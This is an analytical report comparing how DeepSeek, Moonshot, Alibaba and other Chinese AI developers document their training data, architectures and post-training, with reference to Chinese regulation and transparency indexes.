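Multiplying the last two columns gives about 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, 92 percent of it mathematics and code. The total is about 0.03 percent of V3's pre-training corpus. The counts aren't entirely clear, because the text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing tasks and 12,000 questions about harmful requests, which the table may or may not include.

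DeepSeek also explains how it made many of the examples. To get the first few thousand, it had R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, attempt each problem several times. It kept the attempts that were correct and readable, and had V3 tidy them up. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a model imitated that style in further examples, and the annotators checked the results. For code, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Because these sites don't publish their test cases, DeepSeek had V2.5 write programs to generate new ones. It kept those that correct solutions passed and that exposed mistakes in incorrect solutions.

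A commentary on Springer Nature Communities criticizes DeepSeek for giving these counts in the supplement without saying where the data came from, how it was collected, or whether it raises copyright problems. This criticism is fair for the mathematics problems, which DeepSeek describes only as exam questions and competition problems, but a little too harsh for the programming problems, whose sources DeepSeek names.

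### V4 and its model card

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a pre-training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, made up of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". DeepSeek says that since V3 it has filtered out web pages that looked mass-produced or templated, to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by training on other models' output. It also built a larger multilingual corpus, gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports, and, in a middle phase of training, added "agentic data", presumably records of models using tools to carry out tasks.

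For V4, DeepSeek kept V3's tokenizer with a few additions and continued to pack several documents into each training sequence. Unlike V3's training, V4's prevents tokens from attending to earlier, unrelated documents in the same sequence.

The new filter might catch some of the pages with OpenAI's answers. But DeepSeek doesn't say how it recognises machine-written text or whether it applied the filter to the corpus carried over from V3.

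DeepSeek's figures don't make clear how much distinct text V4-Pro was trained on. The model trained on 33 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek describes the corpus as "more than 32T" tokens. This could mean that the corpus contains 33 trillion tokens of distinct text, which the model processed once. If DeepSeek counted repetitions, the amount of distinct text could be much smaller.

DeepSeek's April 2026 model card for V4 divides the pre-training data into two main categories, public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties. DeepSeek says that it does not intentionally collect personal information and screens it out as far as possible, but that some may remain because the corpus is so large. For post-training, its researchers write question-and-answer pairs by hand or generate them automatically. A small portion of these may be based on user input, which DeepSeek says it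 anonymises.

Almost none of this is specific to V4. The wording closely follows a general statement on training methods that DeepSeek put on its website in September 2025, seven months before V4 came out. The earlier statement is slightly fuller. It mentions filters for hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement, as well as special safety data and users' right to opt out of training. It also describes a review to find statistical biases in the data and limit their effect on "the model's values", but doesn't specify the biases or values.

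The licensed data is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* supplement, which describes V3's corpus as only web pages and e-books. DeepSeek may have licensed the e-books, or started buying data after V3. It hasn't named any of the sellers.

### What is missing

To know a corpus well enough to study it or build a similar one, an outsider would need at least the following.

| Item | What DeepSeek has published for V4 | What outsiders could learn from it |
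|---|---|---|
| Named sources | broad categories | whether a particular website or book collection was included |
| Share of each source | nothing | which kinds of text the developer favoured |
| Unique tokens and repetitions | one total | how much distinct text there was, and what the model is likely to have memorised |
| Collection dates | nothing | which test questions were already online |
| Crawler's name | nothing | how site owners can block it or find its visits in their logs |
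| Filters and thresholds | a few targets, with no method or cut-off | which kinds of writing were thrown away |
| Order | agent data came in a middle phase | what the model trained on last |
| Generators of synthetic data | the specialists that taught the final model | whether other models' habits or mistakes were passed on |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data | methods, with no counts or sources | which behaviour DeepSeek rewarded, and on which tasks |

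Some of these gaps are old. Stanford CRFM found that documentation for an early DeepSeek model mentioned data "respecting robots.txt", the file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone. To keep out one particular crawler, a site owner must name it in that file. Someone asked for the crawler's name on the model's GitHub page and got no reply. The centre also found no information about where the workers who write and label data live, what DeepSeek pays them or what instructions they receive.

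DeepSeek has become less open about its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data since R1. V4's report has nothing comparable to the table of prompts and examples above, even though V4 has more than ten specialists, each with its own training data.

### What a data-mixture table looks like

Filling several of these gaps doesn't take much space. Reflection, an American start-up, trained the open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks them down as follows:

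| Category | Unique tokens (trillions) | Share of unique tokens | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in English | 5.52 | 40% | 8.33 | 35% | 1.5 |
| Web pages in other languages | 1.67 | 12% | 1.19 | 5% | 0.7 |
| Code | 3.65 | 27% | 8.44 | 35% | 2.3 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 2.69 | 20% | 5.68 | 24% | 2.1 |
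| Everything else | 0.20 | 1% | 0.16 | 1% | 0.8 |
| All categories | 13.73 | 100% | 23.80 | 100% | 1.7 |

The unique tokens are what Reflection had after cleaning and removing duplicates, and the training tokens are what the model processed. Dividing the training tokens by the unique tokens gives the average number of passes through each category. Code makes up 27 percent of the unique tokens but 35 percent of the training tokens, because the model went through it more than twice on average. Non-English web text makes up 12 percent of the unique tokens but only 5 percent of the training tokens, and Reflection left some of it unused. If Reflection had published only the total of 23.8 trillion training tokens, readers could not have known that the model saw so much code, or that there were little more than half as many unique tokens.

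Reflection also describes its filtering. It started with 245 billion raw web pages from outside suppliers and Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. Small classifiers then sorted these by subject so that technical pages could go through separate filters, because a widely used set of rules for spotting junk works badly on technical writing. At their usual settings, the rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the text in Beam's mathematics, code and science pages. That comes to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 percent of all the unique text.

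Readers learn very little from a phrase such as "we filter for quality", because two developers could both write it truthfully and produce very different corpora from the same crawl.

Beam is still not fully open. Reflection keeps its page parser private and describes its suppliers only as third-party providers. Its table covers only five broad categories.

### What the Chinese authorities can see

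Chinese law requires developers to provide more information than they publish. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, must not infringe intellectual property rights, and need consent or another legal basis for using personal information. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also conduct a security assessment and file with the authorities.

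In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) calls Chinese regulation of domestically hosted AI services unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. The Measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so posting weights for foreigners to download doesn't make a developer subject to them. DeepSeek is subject to them because it runs a public chatbot in China.

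China's cybersecurity standards committee spelled out the checks in February 2024, in a document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document:

- a provider must assess each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. This covers content from calls to overthrow the state to ethnic discrimination.
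- it must keep paperwork for everything: licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, collection records for crawled pages and users' authorisation for anything they typed.
- it may not crawl pages whose owners have forbidden it, for instance in robots.txt.
- human reviewers must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the corpus, and at least 96 percent must pass. Keyword lists and classifiers must check at least a tenth of the corpus, with a pass rate of at least 98 percent.

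A provider's filing includes its own security assessment, with the results of these checks, and its rules for annotating data. The Measures also let the authorities inspect providers. An inspected provider must explain the sources, size and types of its training data and give inspectors technical and data support. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which handles the filings, can therefore obtain the named sources that DeepSeek withholds from the public. It may not have the corpus itself, because neither the Measures nor the 2024 document requires developers to hand over a copy, and providers may carry out the assessment themselves. DeepSeek's filings aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much detail the company gave or whether anyone inspected the corpus.

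The checks are also much better at measuring the general character of a corpus than at finding rare items. If one document in 100,000 had a hidden problem, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 4 percent chance of including one. The automatic search covers far more text, but it finds only what its keywords and classifiers target. Passing these checks is evidence that a corpus isn't full of banned content, but it is little help in determining whether the corpus contains exam questions, personal data or deliberately planted text.

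The 2024 document recommends that providers publish a summary of the material in their corpus that involves intellectual property, and that they answer outsiders' questions about it. This is not binding, and the statement DeepSeek published in September 2025 has no such summary. DeepSeek said it was publishing the statement to help people use its models. The South China Morning Post noted that Beijing was stepping up its oversight of the industry at the time.

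### Why withhold the rest?

DeepSeek does not explain in its model card or its statement on training methods why it keeps its training data private. Most explanations are therefore inferences, and they vary in quality.

**Competitive value.** DeepSeek may be withholding its data mixture to keep it from rivals. This is a plausible inference, because a good mixture is expensive to find. Reflection tested each proposed change to its data by training a series of smaller models, and a rival can learn some of the results from Beam's table without running those tests. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 cited the "competitive landscape", along with safety, as a reason for not disclosing the model's architecture or how OpenAI had built its dataset.

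Even a company with this motive has a reason to publish its architecture, because users need it to run the weights. They don't need the corpus, so DeepSeek can withhold that and still have its models widely used. The architecture is valuable to other developers too, and Beam's mixture of experts largely follows DeepSeek's design.

**Copyright and contracts.** The Open Source Initiative's copyright argument would also apply to DeepSeek, since web pages and e-books are mostly under copyright and sellers of licensed data usually forbid resale. These are strong reasons not to publish the corpus, though we can only infer that they are DeepSeek's reasons. Neither restriction explains why DeepSeek won't say what share of the corpus is e-books.

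Developers may withhold their sources because a list of them could serve as evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. No developer is likely to give this reason, so it will probably remain an inference. It fits what is missing fairly well, since a rights holder would first want the names of sources, the crawler and the collection dates. It can't explain why the shares of the training data are missing, since a table as coarse as Beam's would be little use to a plaintiff.

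**Personal data.** DeepSeek says that some personal information may have survived its screening. It doesn't give this as a reason for withholding the text, but it would be a good one, because anyone could search a published corpus for names and addresses. It wouldn't justify withholding a description of the text.

Size is at most an inconvenience in publishing training data. At roughly four bytes per token, 33 trillion tokens would come to about 130 terabytes, some 85 times the size of the Kimi K3 download. Few people could store that much, but Common Crawl distributes larger amounts of text every few months, and the consortium behind Prelude 9B has published its training data.

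R1's fine-tuning data is a useful test of these explanations, because DeepSeek released only samples of it. By the same estimate, the full set would take up about 17 gigabytes, less than many video games. It probably contains little personal data, since most of it is mathematics and code, and DeepSeek's own models wrote most of the answers. Competition is the most obvious reason to withhold it, since another company could fine-tune its own model on the full set, much as DeepSeek did when it trained several smaller models on R1's outputs. That reason is weaker for the answers, because anyone can download R1 and have it generate similar ones. Outsiders can't generate the collection of questions with verified solutions, however, and some of those questions come from exams and contests whose organisers may hold the copyright.

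## How do the main Chinese model families differ in what they document?

DeepSeek's Chinese rivals publish their architectures about as fully as DeepSeek does and are just as reluctant to describe their training data. They differ more in how much they disclose of their training settings, experiments, post-training and engineering code. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a 47-page technical report, while Alibaba released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a model nearly as large, with a model card and a blog post.

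The table compares these two with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much smaller Alibaba model that has its own architecture paper. "None listed" means the release pages don't mention the item.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | technical report | technical report | model card | architecture paper |
| Total / active parameters | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | 125 billion / 6 billion, plus 51 billion in lookup tables |
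| Training tokens | 33 trillion | none on the model card | not stated | about a third of its predecessor's |
| Data mixture | broad categories | collection methods only | not stated | no section on data |
| Training settings | most | optimizer, schedule, context lengths | not stated | optimizer, and tests of other settings |
| Compute or hardware | not stated | only as a gain over K2 | not stated | about a ninth of its predecessor's compute |
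| Post-training data | methods | methods | not stated | not covered |
| Base model released | yes | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| Intermediate checkpoints | no | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| Training code | low-level routines | low-level routines, agent sandboxes | none listed | low-level routines |

### Kimi K3 in two steps

Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July 2026, before anyone could download it. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised the weights by 27 July and a technical report with more about the architecture, training and evaluations. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed the active parameter count, the training datasets and methods, and the licence as still undisclosed. A company that planned to host K3 itself therefore couldn't tell how much computation each token would take, or whether the licence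 would let it sell access.

The same article estimated the active parameters at 50 billion, which is 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896, the share of routed experts that each token goes through. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, later put the number at 104 billion. Each routed expert has three 3,584 × 3,072 matrices, or 33 million parameters, so the sixteen used in each of 92 layers account for about 49 billion of the total. Most of the other 55 billion are in attention and the shared experts, which process every token and so shouldn't be scaled down by 16/896. Anyone who planned to host K3 using the early estimate would have needed about twice the computation they expected.

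K3's weights and configuration file came out on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Before K3's launch, the paper had predicted how large models would combine different kinds of attention, and the configuration file made it possible to test those predictions on K3. Of the model's 93 layers, 24 have full attention, a share just above the predicted range. The predictions couldn't be tested on the 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba had previewed on 19 July, because Alibaba hadn't yet disclosed the model's attention layout.

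Moonshot released the technical report and parts of its infrastructure with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, counts six engineering repositories, all under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which are less restrictive than the licence for the weights. They include fast routines for K3's attention, a library that spreads experts across chips, and the sandbox system used to train the model on agent tasks. Two of the six are demonstrations written by K3.

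Other developers can reuse these parts, but Moonshot hasn't released the complete program that trained K3. In *Kimi K3*, Rots (2026) wrote an independent version of the architecture with parameter counts within 0.1 percent of Moonshot's, but had to choose values for nine fields that the main table of dimensions in Moonshot's report leaves unspecified.

Within eleven days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had disclosed the active parameter count, the licence and much of the method. It has published its methodology for collecting the datasets but not the datasets themselves, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. The model card doesn't name the training hardware. It mentions Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, only in footnotes about benchmarks.

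### Alibaba's largest open model

Alibaba also released its largest model in steps. It launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and said the weights would follow a week later (Alibaba, 2026). They came out on 12 August, according to the release log in Qwen's code repository. Alibaba had published no technical report at launch. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* listed the training data, training methods and knowledge cutoff as undisclosed.

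Qwen's model card covers the architecture well, and readers can check its parameter counts in the same way as V4-Pro's. Each expert has three 8,192 × 2,048 matrices, or 50 million parameters. With 512 routed experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to 2.37 trillion, about 99 percent of the stated total. Each token goes through ten routed experts and one shared expert per layer, which makes 51 billion active expert parameters. The attention layers add about 40 billion, based on the number and size of their heads, and the input and output tables and routers add about 4 billion, for a total of 95 billion, which matches the stated figure.

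The card describes the training only as "Pre-training & Post-training", with no token count, which outsiders could use to estimate the computation. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 95 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for presumed systemic risk, after about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so its much larger successor probably passed the threshold easily. K3 would reach it after 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15.5 trillion that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for the pre-training of its predecessor, K2.

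The open model also differs from the product Alibaba sells. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B accepts only text and always reasons before it answers. Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba describes as the official version based on it, also accepts images, can answer without reasoning and has built-in tools. The benchmark table on the open model's card has a column for Qwen3.8-Max but none under the open model's own name. Alibaba gives twenty notes on its test setup, including time limits and sampling settings, but doesn't say which version it tested. Five of the benchmarks are in-house, so outsiders can't easily rerun them on the downloaded model.

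Alibaba used to document its main releases better. The Qwen3 technical report, from May 2025, gave the size of the training data as 36 trillion tokens, described three stages of pre-training and explained that Alibaba had used its own earlier models to extract text from PDFs and to write synthetic textbooks, questions and code. For Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.8, Alibaba's repository lists blog posts to cite instead of technical reports. It summarizes Qwen3.5's training data as "trillions of multimodal tokens", without giving a more exact number.

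### Published experiments

Alibaba's most detailed recent paper, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes Flash-Next, a model with a twentieth of the Max model's parameters. It reports many of the ablations (experiments that change one part of the design and keep the others fixed) that *DeepSeek-V4* lacks.

Flash-Next and K3 have a similar overall design. About a quarter of their layers look back at individual earlier tokens. The others have no growing cache of keys and values, only a memory of fixed size, which is a matrix S. Flash-Next's version, Gated DeltaNet, updates the memory for each token in three steps:

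S′ = α S

e = v − S′ᵀ k

S = S′ + β k eᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and α, between 0 and 1, makes the old contents fade. The error e is the difference between the new value and the one the memory already returns for that key, and β sets how much of this correction enters the memory. When a key recurs, the new value therefore updates the old entry instead of being added to it. K3's Kimi Delta Attention works the same way but lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates.

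To test this design, Alibaba trained three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 480 billion tokens each. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9 percent across nine benchmarks. Replacing three-quarters of the attention layers with ones that cover only the latest 128 tokens raised the average to 51.2 percent, and using Gated DeltaNet in those layers instead raised it to 53.8 percent. Qiu and colleagues caution that these results don't show which component causes each improvement. The comparison is still much more informative than DeepSeek's comparison of V4-Flash with a larger model trained on different data.

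Most language models add an explicit signal for each token's position, but Alibaba and Moonshot have both tried leaving it out, apparently with different results. Moonshot's K3 gets its information about word order from the way its memory fades, and this evidently works. In Alibaba's test, leaving out the signal made little difference in pre-training, but after post-training the model was much more likely to go on writing without ever stopping. The memory rules or the post-training data might explain the difference, but the two companies have not published enough for anyone to find out.

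DeepSeek started V4's training with small batches and enlarged them, but did not say how quickly. Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba also tested this kind of gradual increase, training a small model on 4 trillion tokens with and without it. Starting at the full batch size gave a slightly lower error, and the gradual increase took 18.8 percent more steps. A developer who copies V4's recipe might therefore be able to skip the increase, though Alibaba's test used a different architecture and far smaller batches.

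The learning rate had a larger effect. A model with 156 billion parameters averaged 60.6 percent across seven benchmarks with settings from Alibaba's new formula, compared with 56.4 percent with the Qwen3.5 recipe. Raising the new learning rate by about 41 percent or lowering it by about 29 percent reduced the average by at most 1.4 points, so other developers wouldn't need to match it exactly.

The five batch-size runs and five learning-rate runs took about 2 × 10²³ operations by the six-operations formula, or 6 percent of V3's total computation. When Alibaba publishes the results, other developers can avoid repeating some of this work.

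The reported failures are useful too. Flash-Next carries four copies of the signal between layers, like V4. Alibaba tried having each layer read only two of them to reduce memory traffic. Pre-training scores barely changed, so developers who looked only at those might have kept the change, but quality fell clearly after post-training and Alibaba dropped it.

Alibaba is also more open about loss spikes, which were a problem for DeepSeek. It trained small models at four times their best learning rate to provoke instability. The old Qwen3.5 design with the AdamW optimizer had 183 spikes per 10,000 steps, while a version with the Muon optimizer and a new gate on the signal between layers had none. Alibaba reports that the full training run also had no spikes, and it published loss curves for the first 276 billion tokens.

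Alibaba discloses little more about Flash-Next's data than about the Max model's. It compares Flash-Next's base version with that of Qwen3.7-Plus, which has 397 billion parameters. Flash-Next scores higher on eight of fourteen benchmarks, with a third of the training tokens and about a ninth of the computation. But Alibaba doesn't give either model's token count or say whether they used the same data mixture, so some of the improvement could come from better data. The open Max model, Alibaba's flagship, uses the older Qwen3.5 design, so none of these experiments shows how Alibaba trained it.

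Moonshot's main efficiency claim is similarly hard to break down. Moonshot reports that K3 needs about 2.5 times less computation than K2 to reach the same error on held-out text. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, it credits the new architecture and better training and data recipes. In a separate experiment Moonshot had published, one component, which lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, saved 20 percent of the computation. That would account for a factor of 1.25, but outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining factor of two comes from the data.

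Moonshot is more precise than DeepSeek about the learning rate. In Moonshot's tests, lowering the rate along a cosine curve throughout training worked better than holding it constant and lowering it at the end. Neurohive notes that Moonshot searched for the best settings separately for each schedule, since settings that suit one can handicap the other. DeepSeek held V4's rate constant for most of the training and published no comparison of schedules.

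Laboratories use what their rivals publish. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces K3's compressed attention to DeepSeek-V2 and its method for balancing the experts to DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot calculates the bias that would give each expert its target share of tokens instead of adjusting the bias in fixed steps, which removes a setting that developers had to tune by hand.

### Post-training and base models

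Moonshot's post-training resembles DeepSeek's. It trained nine specialists, one for each combination of three domains (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and three levels of reasoning effort. To control the effort, it gave each problem a token budget, and any attempt that exceeded the budget got a reward of −1. It then merged the specialists by on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek did, with this reward for each token that the student writes:

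r = log ( p_teacher / p_student ), clipped to a fixed range

The reward is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. DeepSeek instead compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

Moonshot is fairly open about where its training tasks came from. According to Neurohive, specialised versions of earlier Kimi models wrote the agent examples for fine-tuning, and people helped check them. For reinforcement learning, agents searched the web to build a graph of topics, from broad fields down to narrow concepts. They then collected papers, blog posts and code on selected topics and turned them into tasks. For some agent tasks, Moonshot gave the model feedback from one test and checked the result with a second, hidden test, which makes it harder to earn a reward by exploiting flaws in the visible one.

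Moonshot reports that K3's training and evaluation used 51,219,741 isolated sessions, built from 1,505,678 software images. Other developers can download the software that ran the sessions, but they have to create their own tasks because Moonshot has kept its tasks private.

This leaves room for speculation, such as The Decoder's suggestion that K3's relatively weak results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation from a stronger company's model. The evidence is thin, because a model trained mostly on other skills would show the same weakness. Moonshot could make a stronger case against distillation by publishing a sample of K3's fine-tuning examples, as DeepSeek did for R1.

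Base models, which researchers need to study the effects of pre-training alone, are becoming harder to get from both companies. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* download page includes a base model from July 2025. For K2.5, Moonshot released only post-trained checkpoints. The K3 model card offers a single set of weights, which Moonshot had already adapted to four-bit rounding during post-training.

Qiu and colleagues report scores for a base version of Flash-Next, but its model card, which SautronH20 copied to the page *Lexia.V0.05*, describes only post-trained weights. Alibaba's card for the 2.4-trillion-parameter model also describes the download as post-trained. There is a partial precedent in Qwen3, since in 2025 Alibaba released base versions of most sizes but not of the largest, which had 235 billion parameters.

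### GLM, MiniMax and Tencent

Z.ai has published one of the better descriptions of a Chinese corpus. Its 2025 report on GLM-4.5 divides about 23 trillion tokens by stage:

| Stage of GLM-4.5's training | Tokens |
|---|---|
| General text | 15 trillion |
| Code and reasoning | 7 trillion |
| Code from whole repositories | 500 billion |
| Synthetic reasoning | 500 billion |
| Long documents and agent data | 100 billion |

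The GLM-4.5 report says the model trained on the best web pages more than three times. Its table is coarser than Reflection's for Beam and lacks unique token counts, but it shows what the model trained on last. Z.ai also released GLM-4.5's base model. For GLM-5, in February 2026, Z.ai reported 744 billion total parameters, 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens.

MiniMax was unusually specific about reinforcement learning in its 2025 report on MiniMax-M1. It listed training data that included about 50,000 mathematics problems, 53,000 logic problems and 30,000 programming problems. It also reported using 512 H800 chips for three weeks at a rental cost of $534,700, or about $2 per chip-hour, the same rate that DeepSeek assumed for V3. The cost covers only the reinforcement learning, not the pre-training of M1's base model or MiniMax's further training of that model on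 7.5 trillion tokens.

MiniMax has published M4's technical report before its weights, the reverse of Moonshot's order. Readers can study the design but can't yet check the parameter counts or run the model.

Tencent disclosed in 2024 that nearly 1.5 trillion of Hunyuan-Large's 7 trillion training tokens, about a fifth, were synthetic. Few developers disclose this share. DeepSeek doesn't give one for V4, so nobody outside the company knows how much of V4's training data came from other models. Tencent also released Hunyuan-Large's base version.

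Z.ai and MiniMax have also disclosed their spending on computation in financial reports. Epoch AI compares these totals with estimates of what the companies' final training runs cost. The comparison relies on assumptions, because Epoch AI has to match each period of spending to the models released one quarter later and convert estimated operations into dollars. It shows roughly how much each company spends on experiments and other research beyond its final runs, which technical reports rarely reveal, but not how much any single model cost.

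### Releases that go further

Some Chinese companies have released more of the training history than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. In June 2025 the social network company Xiaohongshu published dots.llm1, a mixture of experts with 142 billion total and 14 billion active parameters. It trained the model on 11.2 trillion tokens, without synthetic data in pre-training, and released a checkpoint for every trillion tokens. Researchers can test these checkpoints to find out roughly when the model acquired a skill or memorised a passage, but not which documents were responsible, because Xiaohongshu did not release the corpus.

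Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, did something similar in September 2025 with Ling-mini-2.0, which has 16 billion parameters. The company released base checkpoints saved after 5, 10, 15 and 20 trillion tokens of training. The wide gaps between checkpoints make it harder to tell when the model's behaviour changed, but the model is small enough for a university laboratory to run.

ByteDance released two base versions of Seed-OSS, its 36-billion-parameter model from August 2025, one pre-trained with synthetic instruction data and one without. Many developers now include synthetic questions and answers in pre-training, so their base models learn some assistant behavior before post-training begins. This makes it hard to measure what a post-training method adds. Researchers can apply the same method to both Seed-OSS models and see how much the earlier exposure matters.

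Fully open models in China have come from researchers rather than the large companies. MAP-Neo, a 7-billion-parameter Chinese–English model from 2024, was built by the research community M-A-P with partners in China and abroad, and was trained on 4.5 trillion tokens. The release includes the cleaned corpus, the cleaning and training code, and intermediate checkpoints. Anyone can search the corpus for a particular page, or remove a source and train the model again.

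Renmin University in Beijing followed in December 2024 with YuLan-Mini, a 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The researchers published the data composition for each phase of training, along with intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer state from before the final phase. Others can use the optimizer state to resume training at that point and try a different data mixture for the final phase, which takes far less compute than starting again.

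These projects show that Chinese law doesn't prevent a group from publishing a large corpus, but they are weaker evidence about what DeepSeek or Alibaba could publish. Training V4-Pro took about 50 times as much computation as training MAP-Neo and about 600 times as much as training YuLan-Mini. Both academic teams also relied heavily on data that was already public, and neither had a business that depended on keeping its data from rivals.

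### Has disclosure grown or shrunk?

Between 2024 and 2026, the leading Chinese laboratories published more about model design and how they run training, and less about their training data. K3's engineering code and Flash-Next's experiments are more useful to other developers than most of the material released with Chinese models in 2024.

Chinese developers disclosed the most about their training data in 2025. The R1 paper included a table of prompts and examples, the GLM-4.5 paper described how its corpus was divided, and the M1 paper gave problem counts. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, but later gave no count for its open Max model. DeepSeek published the cost of training V3 but not V4.

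Part of the change may come from the companies releasing different models. Alibaba kept its earlier Max models closed, so a downloadable Max model with little documentation is still an improvement for anyone who wants to run or modify one. The decline is clearest in base models and data, which matter more to researchers than to most users.

Competition could also explain the pattern. Once several laboratories use similar attention, similar mixture-of-experts designs and the same optimizer, data is one of the few advantages left, and publishing an architecture helps competitors less than it used to. But DeepSeek competes in the same market and still publishes the token count and base models for V4.

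## How do the disclosures fare under European law and outside grading?

The largest Chinese laboratories all describe their models' designs in detail but say little about their data. Two research groups have graded them alongside developers from other countries, so we can check whether this pattern is specific to China. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, scores companies on how they build, release and supervise their models. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the training-data summaries that European law requires. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish more about how they build models than OpenAI or Anthropic, but none of the four reveals much about where its data comes from. The Chinese companies are furthest behind on safety and on what happens after release.

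### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one leading model from each. The average score was 40.69; IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Chinese companies were included for the first time. DeepSeek scored 32 for R1 and Alibaba scored 26 for Qwen3, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

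The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the team had made several of the others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The indicators fall into three groups, and the Chinese companies' points are spread unevenly among them:

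| Group of indicators | Available | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model (data, labour, computation, code, cost) | 34 | 11 | 6 | 9.2 |
| The model and its release | 30 | 14 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Use, monitoring and policies after release | 36 | 7 | 8 | 17.8 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 26 | 40.7 |

DeepSeek scored above average on building the model and average on the model itself, so its overall shortfall against the average came entirely from the last group. About two-thirds of Alibaba's shortfall came from that group too. Both companies scored zero on usage statistics, the model's impact and monitoring after release.

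Some of these indicators, such as the five largest government contracts and the share of business customers, have little to do with how open a model is. Others matter a good deal to anyone who runs the weights, such as a process for reporting vulnerabilities and a record of security incidents. Wan and colleagues also warn that the index may reflect Western ideas of accountability, since Chinese companies may work with their government in ways the indicators don't cover.

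A comparison with three closed American developers and IBM shows the same divide. The figures are percentages of the available points.

| Subject | DeepSeek | Alibaba | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data | 17 | 17 | 8 | 25 | 33 | 100 |
| Size and make-up of the data | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Computation | 44 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 100 |
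| Design of the model | 75 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Risks | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Safeguards in the model | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 | 0 | 71 | 57 | 43 | 100 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba are well ahead on model design, and DeepSeek is also ahead on computation. OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead on risks and safeguards. The five companies other than IBM each scored between one and four of the twelve points for acquiring data.

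### Where DeepSeek and Alibaba lost points on data

The first ten indicators concern how a developer acquires its data: its methods, public datasets, web crawling, data from users, licences, and the people who write or label new examples. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on all ten. The standard wasn't especially hard to meet. For most kinds of data, a company had to name only its five largest sources, and it could earn the point for licence payments by saying that its contracts forbid disclosure.

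A company can score zero even if it has disclosed some information. DeepSeek had described V3's pre-training data as web pages and e-books, but Stanford CRFM gave it no point because DeepSeek hadn't made clear whether it crawled the e-books or took them from an existing collection. Alibaba appears to have a licence from China Media Group, the state broadcaster, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, but it also got no point because its own documents name no licensors. Alibaba listed the 119 languages and dialects in Qwen3's training data, but not how much text was in each.

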